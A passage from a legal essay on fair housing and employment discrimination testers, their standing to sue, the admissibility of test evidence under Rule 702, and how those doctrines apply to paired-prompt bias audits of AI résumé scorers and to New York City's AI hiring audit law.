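The court's other reason was that discrimination is often hard to prove without testers. The University of Iowa Legal Clinic (2020) points out that a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know who else applied, who was hired or why. The clinic also cites the sociologist Devah Pager, who found that even trained testers had great difficulty reading an interviewer's cues. Seng (2016) argues in *Testing for Housing Discrimination in the United States* that testing is often the only available way to show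 a housing provider's discriminatory motive. The same reasoning applies more strongly to an applicant scored by software, because she has no interviewer to observe and may not know that a score exists.

### What a few tests have proved

Judges and juries have found landlords liable on far less evidence than a research study would need. *Davis v. Mansards* involved a handful of Black applicants and testers at one large complex, and the court awarded two of the testers $5,000 and $2,500 for emotional distress. In *United States v. Balistrieri* (1992), the Seventh Circuit upheld a finding that a landlord had lied to Black testers about available apartments. It also upheld a $2,000 award to each tester, although it suggested that people who test for a living may feel less humiliated than real home seekers.

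Many cases settle before a court weighs the tests. In 2009 Geneva Terrace Apartments in La Crosse, Wisconsin, repeatedly told a Black couple, Marcus and Brenda Young, that it had no vacancies, despite its advertisements. A white friend telephoned and was told that units were available. Fifteen minutes later Brenda Young called and was again told there were none. A fair housing group then sent two matched pairs, and both tests showed the same difference in treatment. HUD and the state each issued charges, and the owners settled for $47,500, according to HUD. With so few comparisons, it mattered that the results were all consistent and that real applicants had complained first.

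The Justice Department's *Fair Housing Testing Program* resolved 111 cases and recovered more than $15.3 million between 1992 and February 2025. Those figures leave out investigations that found nothing, so they don't measure how often tests mislead. Still, landlords who settle presumably expect a jury to take the tests seriously. Bob Butters, a lawyer for the National Association of Realtors for 11 years, called such evidence "extremely powerful" in the Los Angeles Times article *Use of Housing Bias Testers Seen as Powerful Yet Controversial Tool*.

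Testers have also lost in court. The trial judge in the Ohio steering case relied partly on tests to find discrimination, and an appeals court partly reversed the judgment in 1985. In *Parr v. Woodmen of the World* (1987), a federal judge in Georgia ruled against a man who had sought an interview mainly to create a discrimination claim and never formally applied. The judge added that even being rejected would not have harmed him, because he did not want the job.

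Most of the Justice Department's testing cases involved agents who misrepresented the availability of apartments or offered different terms to different people. A jury can check what an agent said about availability against whether the apartment was vacant. Sometimes the words are enough on their own. The National Association of Realtors recounts that in *Jancik v. HUD* (1995), the Seventh Circuit upheld the finding against a landlord who said that he did not want families with children and asked callers about their race. The witness theory has its best record with false statements, unequal terms and openly stated preferences, and much less of a record with matters of degree, such as a slightly lower score.

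### Who may sue over a test

Even a convincing test may not give anyone the right to sue. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. That injury is not obvious when a tester never wanted the apartment or job.

The Supreme Court dealt with a version of this problem in *Evers v. Dwyer* (1958). A Black man who had never ridden a bus in Memphis boarded one and sat in the white section to challenge the segregation law. The Court let him sue over his removal.

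In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court extended the principle to housing testers. Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, asked several times about apartments near Richmond, Virginia, and the company told her there were none. It told a white tester, Kent Willis, that it had vacancies. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to tell "any person" because of race that a home is unavailable when it is available. The Court read this as giving everyone a right to truthful information. Coleman could sue because the company had lied to her, even if she expected the lie and had no intention of renting. Willis had heard the truth, so he could not sue on that ground.

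The Court also let the testers' sponsor, Housing Opportunities Made Equal, sue in its own right because it alleged that the company's racial steering had impaired its counseling and referral services. The Seventh Circuit had earlier denied standing to a fair housing council, but it applied *Havens* in *Village of Bellwood v. Dwivedi* and reached the opposite result.

Title VII has no equivalent right to truthful information about jobs, and appeals courts have disagreed about whether employment testers can sue. In *Fair Employment Council v. BMC Marketing* (1994), Black testers sued an employment agency, alleging that it refused to refer them for jobs. The D.C. Circuit held that they could not seek an injunction because they had not shown that the agency was likely to injure them again. They could not get damages either, because the events took place before Congress added damages to Title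 VII in 1991.

The Seventh Circuit was more generous in *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), in which two Black testers had applied for receptionist jobs in the Chicago area. The court let them sue under Title VII, reasoning that the statute protects applicants from discrimination whether or not they would have accepted an offer. It rejected their claim under section 1981, an older civil rights law about the right to make contracts, because they had not wanted a contract. The two decisions conflict less than they appear to because, as the EEOC had observed in 1996, the D.C. Circuit's reason for denying damages does not apply to later conduct.

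The EEOC concluded in its 1996 guidance that testers may file charges and may obtain damages, attorney's fees and an injunction, but not back pay, since they never wanted the job. Only the tester whom the employer treated worse can bring the charge, and the other tester is a witness. Even if a tester has no standing to sue, the agency can investigate the charge and bring its own case.

That guidance was still on the EEOC's list in June 2026, but the agency has been withdrawing similar guidance. The EEOC (2026) announced in January that it had rescinded its harassment guidance, and SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026) reported another withdrawal in October. Rescinding the tester guidance would not undo *Kyles*, but it could make the agency less willing to act on testers' charges.

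The Supreme Court has meanwhile made it harder for organizations to establish standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical associations challenged the regulation of an abortion drug and claimed injury from the money they had spent opposing it. The Court unanimously held that an organization cannot create standing by spending money to gather information and advocate against a defendant. It called *Havens* an unusual case in which the company's lies interfered directly with a counseling service that the organization already ran. A fair housing group that counsels renters can still argue that it suffered this kind of interference, but a group that only conducts tests and publishes the results will find that much harder.

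Individual testers also have some reason for concern. In 2023 the Supreme Court heard the case of a disability-rights tester who sued hotels over missing accessibility information on their websites, although she had no plans to stay at them. It dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether she had standing.

### From a tester's notes to a prompt log

An auditor can give the same kind of testimony about a language model. In the invented hiring example, she would tell the court that she submitted one résumé under two names, that the scorer returned 82 for Greg Baker and 76 for Jalen Washington, and that the log is a true copy of what she sent and received. She would be reporting what the scorer did, not whether the résumé deserves an 82. A tester likewise reports that an agent said an apartment was taken, without vouching that it was.

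The auditor's record would be better than Elbert's. The outcome of the Richardson trial depended partly on whether Elbert had asked the manager to hold the apartment, and a complete log of a typed exchange would settle a question like that. Nobody could repeat Elbert's visit under the same conditions, but the scorer's vendor can submit the two résumés again. For a rerun to be fair, the auditor has to record the date, the model version, the settings and any instructions that accompanied the résumé, because vendors change their models. Vendors often keep their own records of requests, so an auditor who ran 500 pairs and brought only the worst one to court would risk being caught.

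Written tests are already used in enforcement. HUD reports that the Spokane group sent it nine lending cases at the end of one federal grant, and that eight were based on e-mail tests. However, people at the lenders answered those e-mails, and a jury could assess their motives.

The Justice Department's footnote limits this theory. The two scores in a pair are facts, and so is a count, such as how many times in 50 pairs the résumé with the Black-associated name scored lower. But an auditor who says that the scorer deducts an average of four points from Black applicants in general is drawing the kind of conclusion that the department classed as opinion. A single pair can therefore reach the jury without an expert, while the estimate from a much larger and better audit cannot, which is awkward for anyone who wants auditors to do more thorough work.

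Defendants will object that a jury can infer a rental agent's motive from his lie, but a model that gives a score of 76 has no motive to infer. The enforcement side can answer that the pair shows directly that a different name would have produced a different result, which testers have to show by inference. Other evidence can prove what the employer intended.

In 1995 Justice Department testers found that agents at Kendall House, an apartment complex in Florida, offered apartments to white visitors and told Black visitors there were none. Former employees explained only after the department sued that the owner had told agents to color in the letters O and P in "Rental Application" when the applicant was Black, according to *Understanding the Federal Fair Housing Testing Program* by AJJCS, a consultancy that advises apartment owners. The defendants settled for $1 million. Prompt pairs could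 similarly justify a demand for a vendor's internal tests and an employer's e-mails, where evidence of intent is likely to be.

Motive is also less of an obstacle when the output is a false statement. Suppose a landlord's leasing chatbot tells people with Black-associated names that a vacant apartment is taken. A jury can check that answer against the rent roll. Landlords are generally responsible for what their employees tell home seekers, and the enforcement side would argue that the same should apply to what their chatbots say. The vendor might reply that its product treats Hispanic and Asian applicants well. That reply would probably have limited force under *Richardson*, where the landlord had rented to tenants of Indian origin and the court called that "highly inconclusive" on whether he had discriminated against the Richardsons.

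The objection about chance is harder to answer. Courts have let juries consider whether a human agent gave two testers different answers for some trivial reason. Jurors have dealt with people all their lives, so they have some sense of how often a person says "nothing is available" by mistake. The department's claim that jurors need no expert help depends on this kind of ordinary experience, which gives them little basis for judging whether a six-point gap between two runs of a résumé scorer is unusual.

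The best reply is to repeat each prompt and log how much the scores vary. With 50 runs under each name, a jury can see that variation for itself. A housing group can explain that it sent only two pairs because each one took testers a day's work. An auditor who could have repeated a prompt for pennies has no such excuse, and a jury may reasonably hold that against her. Treating the auditor as an ordinary witness can therefore be more demanding than it first appears. Repeated runs also give the defendant an opening, because the spread of 100 scores is a measurement, and the defendant will argue that measurements require an expert.

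The remaining difficulty is showing injury. Jalen Washington does not exist, so nobody lied to him or refused him a job. Coleman had a claim in *Havens* because she was a real Black woman who had received false information, and an auditor who invents both applicants has no similar claim. After *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the auditor's organization cannot rely on the cost of the audit as its injury either.

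One solution is to use a real person as the tester. If a Black tester wrote to a leasing chatbot under her own name and it falsely told her that nothing was available, her position would be close to Coleman's. This would not work with a résumé scorer that reports to the employer and tells the applicant nothing.

For scorers, the enforcement side would separate the right to sue from the evidence, as the D.C. Circuit did in *BMC Marketing*. The court held that the council's standing would have to come from harm connected with the agency's treatment of genuine job seekers, but that the tests could serve as evidence of a pattern. The EEOC and the Justice Department can sue without being injured themselves. A real applicant whom the scorer marked down can also sue and offer the prompt pairs as supporting evidence, much as the Richardsons offered Elbert's visit.

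## The case for holding audits to the rules for scientific evidence

A jury can decide whether a tester is telling the truth about a visit, but defendants in testing cases argue that honesty is not enough, because a truthful tester may have asked for a different kind of house than her partner did. Whether two visits were comparable depends on the test's design and how closely the testers followed it. On this view, anyone who tells a court that a set of tests shows discrimination is drawing a scientific conclusion, and the judge should check the method before the jury hears the conclusion.

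### What Rule 702 requires

Rule 702 lets a qualified expert give an opinion on four conditions. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the opinion must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the expert must have applied them reliably to the case. *Daubert* gave judges a list of questions for judging reliability:

- Can someone test the method, and has anyone done so?
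- Have other specialists reviewed it, and has it appeared in print?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do any standards control how people carry it out?
- Does the relevant field generally accept it?

A judge may use some of these questions and ignore others. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to cover experts whose knowledge is technical or practical rather than scientific, so it also applies to people who run testing programs.

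An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023 made explicit in the rule that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets all four conditions. This is the same preponderance standard, applied to the reliability of the testimony rather than to whether the defendant discriminated. The rules committee acted because many judges had been treating doubts about an expert's data or application of a method as questions of weight and leaving them to the jury.

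### The steering tests in Florissant

The most detailed application of these rules to testers is Judge Limbaugh's (2001), in *Met. St. Louis Equal Housing Opportunity Council v. Gordon A. Gundaker*, the Missouri case in which the Justice Department argued that testers are ordinary witnesses. In 1996 officials in Florissant, a suburb of St. Louis, suspected that real estate agents were steering buyers by race. They had only an anonymous telephone call as evidence and no identified victim, so the city asked the Equal Housing Opportunity Council, a nonprofit group, to investigate.

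From January to March 1996, the council sent Black and white testers, alone or as couples, to six real estate agencies, counting two Gundaker offices separately. The coordinator, James Buchanan, had come to the council from law enforcement the year before. He trained the testers for five to six hours, sent them on practice tests, and later compared their report forms line by line and mapped the houses they had seen. He and the council's director concluded that five of the agencies were steering and cleared the sixth, the only one that was Black-owned.

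A new coordinator, Bernadine Parker, retested the other five in 1997. Instead of holding practice tests, she sent inexperienced testers on real tests alongside experienced ones. The testers now telephoned the agency first, and their forms no longer included a map. The council again concluded that both Gundaker offices were steering.

After a two-day hearing, Limbaugh found both rounds seriously flawed. Neither coordinator knew HUD's national studies well or had used their protocol. Some forms directed testers to the City of Florissant and others to the "Florissant area." That inconsistency is especially damaging in a steering case, where the outcome being measured is the location of the houses testers are shown. Two testers who name different areas may see houses in different places whatever their race.

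Several testers also departed from the script by changing their invented backgrounds, their reasons for calling or the type of house they wanted. Some left parts of the form blank. When agents called back with more houses, some testers went to see them and others didn't. Buchanan had usually debriefed testers within about 48 hours, using a form. Parker just talked to them, sometimes by telephone and sometimes without their reports in front of her, and at least one tester was never debriefed. A defense expert found that another tester had completed the report form two years after the test.

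At Gundaker's offices, the Black and white testers dealt with different agents, so any difference in their treatment could reflect the agents' habits. The Black-owned agency was the only one where every tester dealt with the same person, the owner, and the only one the council cleared. The design of the tests could therefore explain why it alone passed.

Limbaugh's opinion would be a better guide to test design if it had sorted these faults by how much they could mislead. Blank forms mostly lose information, and random departures from a script are as likely to hide steering as to imitate it. Mismatched areas and agents are worse because they can produce a difference in a single pair even when there is no discrimination.

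### The analysis of the results

The council's statistical expert was William Peterman, an urban geographer who had never designed or supervised a test of real estate agents. He analyzed the results in three ways and concluded that Gundaker had steered buyers.

- He used a t-test, which compares two averages, and later conceded that he had applied it incorrectly. He learned of the mistake from an article by the housing economist John Yinger.
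- He used a chi-square test, which compares counts and in its usual form treats every observation as independent. The two visits in a matched pair are not independent, and Peterman admitted that no published work supported using the test on such data.
- He used a "nearest neighbor" test, which measures how closely points on a map cluster. He admitted that it could not show steering.

The council tried to defend the chi-square test by arguing that the data were not matched pairs, although it had described them as matched pairs in both of its published reports.

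Peterman's more basic mistake was never looking at the testers' forms. He had acknowledged the principle of "garbage in, garbage out," but he worked from a data set that council staff had prepared and took their word that they had collected the data properly. Mike Tiktinsky, a statistician for the defense, compared the data set with the forms and found that the number of houses often didn't match. He could also find no consistent rule for which tests the analysis left out.

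Another dispute was over whether agents could tell a caller's race by voice. This mattered because many tests began by telephone, and an agent who could not tell which caller was Black could not have treated the callers differently because of race. Shanna Smith, who headed the National Fair Housing Alliance, would have testified that agents can identify race this way. Limbaugh excluded her opinion because she had no training in linguistics, did not know how people in St. Louis speak and had never heard the testers.

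### Is there a separate standard for enforcement tests?

The council's main defense was that these were enforcement tests, so research standards did not apply. Limbaugh noted that the council's own reports described a study of the local housing market, and that no one had complained about a particular agent. He also quoted Yinger, whom both sides accepted as an authority, as saying that researchers and enforcers use the same technique.

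The council's bigger problem was that its witnesses could not say what the enforcement standard was. Clifford Schrupp, who had run Detroit's fair housing center since 1973, offered only the usual three conditions, which he had learned from lawyers: legal coverage, preserved evidence and a specific violation. A test can meet all three and still lead to the wrong conclusion about why the agent treated two people differently. Schrupp and Smith both said that no standards governed the reliability of fair housing tests.

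Limbaugh went too far in finding no difference between the two kinds of testing. Enforcement testers can reasonably choose their own targets and decide when to follow up, but that doesn't excuse sending two testers to ask for different things and then attributing the different answers to race.

Limbaugh also called testers "probably the best means" of showing fair housing violations, and said tests that closely followed current social science methods might satisfy Rule 702. He barred Peterman, Schrupp and Smith from defending the tests or telling the jury that the data showed steering. He let the defense use Tiktinsky and a sociologist, David Graeven, to criticize the tests.

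Six days later, the same judge at the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused to exclude the tests themselves. He held that the flaws affected how much weight the tests should carry, denied Gundaker's request for judgment without a trial, and left the case on the jury calendar for March 7, 2001. Gundaker could call experts to explain why the comparisons were unreliable, but the council could not call any to respond.

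The scientific standard therefore excluded the council's interpretation of the weak tests but let the jury see the tests themselves. That exclusion is tolerable when the evidence is a conversation that jurors can interpret for themselves. It would do more harm to an auditor with 10,000 scores from a language model, because the jury would see the scores but hear only the defendant's expert explain what they meant.

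### Expert evidence in the foreclosure cases

One trial judge's ruling does not bind another, and two recent cases were less strict with field investigators. After the 2008 financial crisis, the National Fair Housing Alliance and local groups sent investigators to inspect foreclosed houses owned by banks. They counted visible problems such as trash, broken windows and missing "For Sale" signs, and compared white neighborhoods with non-white ones. The cases raised the same question of how scientific an enforcement investigation has to be, although the investigations were not paired tests with human testers.

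The case against Bank of America covered 1,405 houses in 37 metropolitan areas. The plaintiffs' sociologist, Jacob Rugh, found an average of 3.06 more problems per house in non-white areas. In *National Fair Housing Alliance et al v. Bank of America*, Judge Stephanie Gallagher (2023) admitted his regression analysis, which estimated how much of the gap remained after accounting for other factors. The bank said that the data were flawed and that Rugh had left out important variables, but Gallagher treated both objections as affecting how much weight the analysis deserved, not whether it could be admitted.

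She also admitted much of the testimony that Limbaugh would have excluded. She let Pamela Kisch, who had run a Michigan fair housing center for nearly 30 years, compare the investigation with traditional testing and tell the jury that enforcement would suffer if every test had to meet scientific standards. She did not let Kisch say what the Fair Housing Act requires, because that is a question of law.

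In March 2023 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland let *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Bank of America, N.A.* continue, in another ruling by Judge Gallagher. The bank relied on a 2016 decision in which HUD had rejected a complaint against another bank that used the same method. HUD's main objection was that a single visit cannot show whether a house is getting better or worse, because a bank might be repairing the shabbier of two houses and neglecting the other. HUD also wanted investigators to compare houses that were similar in value, age and condition when the bank acquired them, because "similar houses cannot be moved from one neighborhood to another."

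For 109 of the houses, the bank's expert compared brokers' estimates of value before and after repairs. The typical difference was 22 percent in white areas and 67 percent in minority areas, which suggests that the minority-area houses were already in worse condition when the bank took them over. The groups replied that investigators had visited, on average, nearly a year after the bank acquired the houses, and that houses the bank had owned longer did not have fewer problems. When Rugh added variables the defense had proposed, 61 percent of the gap remained.

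Gallagher thought a jury should resolve this, but she rejected the suggestion that practical obstacles lower the plaintiffs' burden of proof. An investigator's difficulties in the field can help explain the choice of method, but they don't make up for a comparison that fails to isolate race.

Judge Manish Shah (2025), in *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Deutsche Bank National Trust*, took a similar approach to a parallel investigation of 1,276 houses. He admitted a regression by Ian Ayres, a Yale economist and law professor, that controlled for 85 non-racial variables. The groups had thrown away most of their handwritten inspection forms after entering them in a database. A defense expert reran the analysis using the original forms that survived for 267 houses and found no statistically significant racial gap. Ayres reran it on 256 houses with unrevised database entries, and the gap remained.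 Shah let the jury decide which subset to believe. Limbaugh had counted a similar mismatch between forms and data against Peterman.

Shah was stricter about analysis than about data. One expert, a former head of code enforcement in New Orleans, had scored photographs of 100 houses and reported a statistically significant gap. Shah let him describe the problems he saw but excluded his t-test because the expert never explained why it suited the data. Ayres had run a separate comparison in which reviewers scored photographs without knowing the neighborhood's racial makeup. Shah excluded that too, because it omitted the control variables used in the main analysis. Shah let Kisch testify about test design, but not that a 30-day grace period for the bank was reasonable, because she gave no reason for choosing 30 days.

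Neither judge mentioned *Gundaker* when ruling on Kisch's testimony. The rulings can be partly reconciled, because Rugh and Ayres used an accepted method competently and Peterman did not, but they still conflict on how to treat bad data. Gallagher ruled before the 2023 amendment. Shah ruled after it, but relied on appeals court decisions from 2013 that leave the quality of an expert's data to the jury. A judge who applies the amendment as written could require the plaintiff to show, before trial, that the data are probably good enough to support the opinion, which would be closer to Limbaugh's approach.

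### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

The Florissant tests failed because people ran them badly. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that even a well-run test can mislead, because employers also react to traits that the researcher does not match or record. If those traits are better on average in one group of testers, the result is biased. Heckman and Siegelman showed that it can be biased even when the averages are equal, if the traits vary more in one group than in the other.

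Suppose that each applicant has an unseen score that follows a bell curve with an average of zero. The spread, or standard deviation, is 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. An employer who ignores race selects everyone whose unseen score is above a cut-off c. For a group with spread σ, the share selected is

1 − Φ(c/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a cut-off of 1, the employer selects 16 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B. With a cut-off of −1, the shares are 84 percent and 75 percent. The same fair employer seems to discriminate against A in one study and against B in the other.

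The cut-off depends partly on the qualifications the researcher assigns. An applicant with weak qualifications on paper needs an unusually good unseen score to succeed, while one with strong qualifications needs only to avoid a very bad score. A researcher who gives every applicant the same qualifications may therefore unknowingly determine the direction of the result.

According to Oh and Yinger, Yinger replied the same year that unmatched traits were unlikely to be an important source of bias in housing tests. The arithmetic supports this reply where unseen traits matter little. If the spreads of those traits were 0.1 and 0.15, almost nobody in either group would pass a cut-off of 1, and almost everybody would pass a cut-off of −1. The reply is less convincing for job interviews, where personality matters more.

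Written tests also have part of this problem. Randomly assigning names balances the contents of the applications across groups, but an employer who reads a name may still guess at what the application leaves out, and may believe that the missing traits vary more in one group.

### Neumark's correction

In 2012 the economist David Neumark proposed remedying this by deliberately varying the applicants' qualifications. The table continues the example. Its last column adds real discrimination by an employer who subtracts half a point from everyone in group B.

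| Qualifications on paper | Unseen score needed without a penalty | Group A selected | Group B selected, no penalty | Group B selected, half-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Above 1 | 16% | 25% | 16% |
| Medium | Above 0 | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| Strong | Above −1 | 84% | 75% | 63% |

A study that used only weak applications would miss the discrimination, because the employer selects 16 percent of each group at that level. Testing all three levels shows that better qualifications help group B less than group A. Converting the percentages back to positions on the bell curve gives −1, 0 and 1 for group A, and −1, −0.33 and 0.33 for group B. Group B moves two-thirds as far as group A at each step, so its spread must be 1.5 times as large. At the medium level, group B is 0.33 below where it would be without a penalty. Multiplying 0.33 by the spread of 1.5 gives 0.5, the penalty the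 employer imposed.

The calculation depends on the employer valuing a given qualification equally in both groups, which may not be the case. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that better credentials raised callbacks more for white names than for Black ones. Neumark's method would attribute this to a wider spread among Black applicants, but employers may instead have given Black applicants less credit for the same achievements, which is also discrimination.

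In 2019, Neumark and Judith Rich applied the correction to ten earlier experiments that had varied qualifications enough to allow it. The housing results held up, but just over half of the estimates of hiring discrimination fell to near zero or lost statistical significance. This suggests that Yinger was largely right about housing and that Heckman and Siegelman had good reason to worry about employment.

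Their objection has less force in law than in economics. An economist may want to separate an employer's dislike of a group from its guesses about the group's unseen traits, but Title VII does not excuse decisions based on those guesses. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not charge women more for their pensions on the ground that women live longer on average. An employer who rejects a Black applicant because of a belief about how much Black applicants vary is still deciding by race. The objection is a defense only when the testers themselves differed, since the employer may then have reacted to that difference.

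### When both testers are the same text

In a paired-prompt audit, the two applicants have no manner, voice or history outside the prompt, so the part of the objection about real differences between testers does not apply. A model may still treat a name as a sign of something the résumé omits, but its output then depends on the name, which is what the audit is designed to detect. Whether the name conveys race or something else, such as social class, is a separate problem.

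An audit's result can also depend on the cut-off score. Suppose that over many runs a scorer gives a résumé an average of 74 under either of two names, but the standard deviation is 4 under the first name and 6 under the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, an employer who interviews everyone scoring above 78 would interview the candidate in 16 percent of runs under the first name and 25 percent under the second. With a cut-off of 70, the figures would be 84 and 75 percent. An auditor who reported only the averages would miss both gaps, and one who tested a single cut-off could get the direction of the gap wrong for an employer that uses a different one.

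This problem is easier to solve when auditing a model than when auditing an employer. If the model returns a numeric score, the auditor can measure the spread by repeating the prompt, without Neumark's indirect calculation. If it answers only yes or no, the auditor can vary the strength of the résumé, as Neumark proposed. In either case, an audit that uses one résumé at one level of quality is weak evidence about other applicants.

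Most of the faults in the Florissant tests also disappear. A script can send the prompts without improvised background details, and software can save every answer in full. HUD's complaint about houses does not apply either, because an auditor can put different names on the same résumé. But Peterman's errors would be just as damaging in a prompt audit. An analyst can still choose the wrong statistical test, or trust a summary table without reading the model's answers.

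Pooling data is another danger. Shah discussed a 2022 ruling in Cook County's lending case against Wells Fargo, in which a judge excluded an analysis that mixed loans the bank had made with loans it had bought from other lenders. An auditor who averages results from several vendors' models would have the same trouble proving what any one model did.

Kisch's practical objection to scientific standards is much weaker for paired-prompt audits, because an auditor can repeat a prompt cheaply. Repeated runs also let the auditor measure the noise floor, which is close to the error rate that courts consider under *Daubert*. The remaining expense is the expert, whom a rejected applicant may be unable to afford. That is a good reason not to require an expert for every use of a prompt pair, but it doesn't justify careless analysis by an organization that has run thousands of pairs.

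### Which parts of an audit need an expert

Gallagher made one ruling that would help auditors with little money. Lindsay Augustine, a manager at the National Fair Housing Alliance, had used Excel to select the houses for which the bank's contractor accepted responsibility and to summarize the racial gap among them. Gallagher rejected the contractor's claim that this was expert analysis, because Augustine had worked with the data firsthand and simple spreadsheet work needs no special training. By that reasoning, an auditor could report the average scores from her own runs as an ordinary witness. She would probably still need an expert to say how likely a gap between those averages was to arise by chance.

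In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, and it took comments until February 2026. The rule would apply when a party offers such evidence without an expert and the same evidence would have to satisfy Rule 702 if it came from a human witness. The judge could then admit it only if it met Rule 702's reliability conditions. The draft exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. The rule is not in force, and on the judiciary's usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

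As drafted, the rule would have little effect on a plain log of prompts and answers, which an auditor offers only to show what the scorer did. It could matter a good deal if she used a second model to grade thousands of written answers for hostility, because she would then be relying on that model's judgment. It could also restrict an employer who offered the scorer's output, without a supporting expert, as proof that a rejected applicant was less qualified.

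## The case for testing the system actually in use

An audit can meet every condition of Rule 702 and still test the wrong system. In the invented hiring example, the auditor learns how a language model scores two résumés under her own instructions. The employer may use different instructions, remove names before the model sees them, or have a recruiter read every application regardless of its score. Critics of laboratory audits conclude that the auditor's prompts prove nothing about an employer. They want evidence from the deployed system and the decisions it produced for real applicants.

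Housing tests never had this problem, because testers spoke to the landlord's own agent. Auditing a bare model is more like testing an agent at one company to show what a similarly trained agent did at another. Tamkin and colleagues removed most of a disparity by adding a short instruction, which supports the objection. An employer's instructions could also create a disparity that the bare model doesn't have.

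If a vendor's product runs on the model an auditor tested in the laboratory, a large gap in her results makes a gap in the product somewhat more likely. But unless she knows what the vendor added to the model, she can't say how much more likely, and a judge should give her result little weight on its own.

### The impact ratio

The standard way to study real decisions is to compare how often different groups succeed. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance, and its impact ratio is

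impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

Under the four-fifths rule, investigators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which federal agencies have begun to withdraw, but researchers and auditors still use it.

Suppose a résumé scorer recommends 20 of 50 white applicants and 15 of 50 Black applicants. The rates are 40 and 30 percent, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. That falls below the line, but a difference of five people could easily be chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore applied a second test when they studied a commercial hiring tool. With selection rates s₁ and s₂, group sizes n₁ and n₂, and a rate p for the two groups combined, they calculated

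z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

They counted a disparity only if z was at least 1.96 in size, which chance alone would produce about one time in 20. In the small example, z is only 1.05. With the same percentages but 500 applicants in each group, z is 3.3, so the disparity counts.

An impact ratio can reveal harm that a matched pair misses, such as when a penalty for employment gaps lowers women's selection rate.

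### New York City's audit law

New York City has built a law around this ratio. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021, covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that an employer may not use such a tool without a bias audit and the required notices.

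New York City's AI hiring law requires employers to have an independent auditor calculate a tool's impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity every year, and to publish a summary, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Each violation can cost up to $1,500 per day. But the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer whose recruiters only consult a score can decide that the law doesn't apply.

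*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audit measures only disparate impact, and only by race and gender, so it would not detect disparities by age or disability. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues observe in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) that the law also does not require employers to address a disparity. They report that employers published only 19 audits in the law's first six months.

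In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" after reviewing its work from July 2023 through June 2025. DLA Piper summarizes the findings:

- DCWP had checked 32 published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.
- City operators misdirected 75 percent of the comptroller's test calls to the 311 hotline about hiring software, so those complaints never reached DCWP.
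- DCWP staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether an employer had broken the law.

DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it also had trouble detecting violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the comptroller's statement (republished by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), and that problem is harder to fix. Enforcement that depends on employers' records works poorly when employers decide whether to produce them. An outsider with a set of prompts at least doesn't need the employer to volunteer information.

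### Disparities that pooling hides

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records that auditors rarely see. Pymetrics, a hiring-software company, asked applicants to play online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of people chosen at random from its database. The model then recommended applicants whose results resembled the employees'. The researchers analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 through December 2022.

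When they pooled all the positions, every group passed the four-fifths rule. They then examined each position separately, excluding positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. In the table, the pooled impact ratio is each group's rate divided by the white rate.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions examined | Positions with adverse impact |
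|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

The figures in the last column are corrected for the fact that hundreds of separate tests will produce some false alarms. Without that correction, the figure for Black applicants is 17.6 percent. About 26 percent of applications from Black applicants and 15 percent of those from Asian applicants went to the affected positions. If the models had recommended both groups for those positions at the rate of the most successful group, nearly 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

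Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, explains the effect with warehouse and finance jobs. Suppose a tool recommends 80 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants for warehouse work, but 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for finance. When the two jobs are pooled, the tool recommends 100 of 200 applicants in each group, so the ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 1.0. For finance alone, the ratio is 0.5.

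The city's guidance on Local Law 144 describes vendors giving auditors historical data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the guidance doesn't address the difference between pooled and per-position ratios. An employer could publish a passing result for a tool that fails in the position the employer is filling. The researchers want auditors to calculate ratios for each position, which also matches how federal guidelines treat an employer's hiring. This makes the samples smaller, and many positions will have too few applicants for a firm conclusion.

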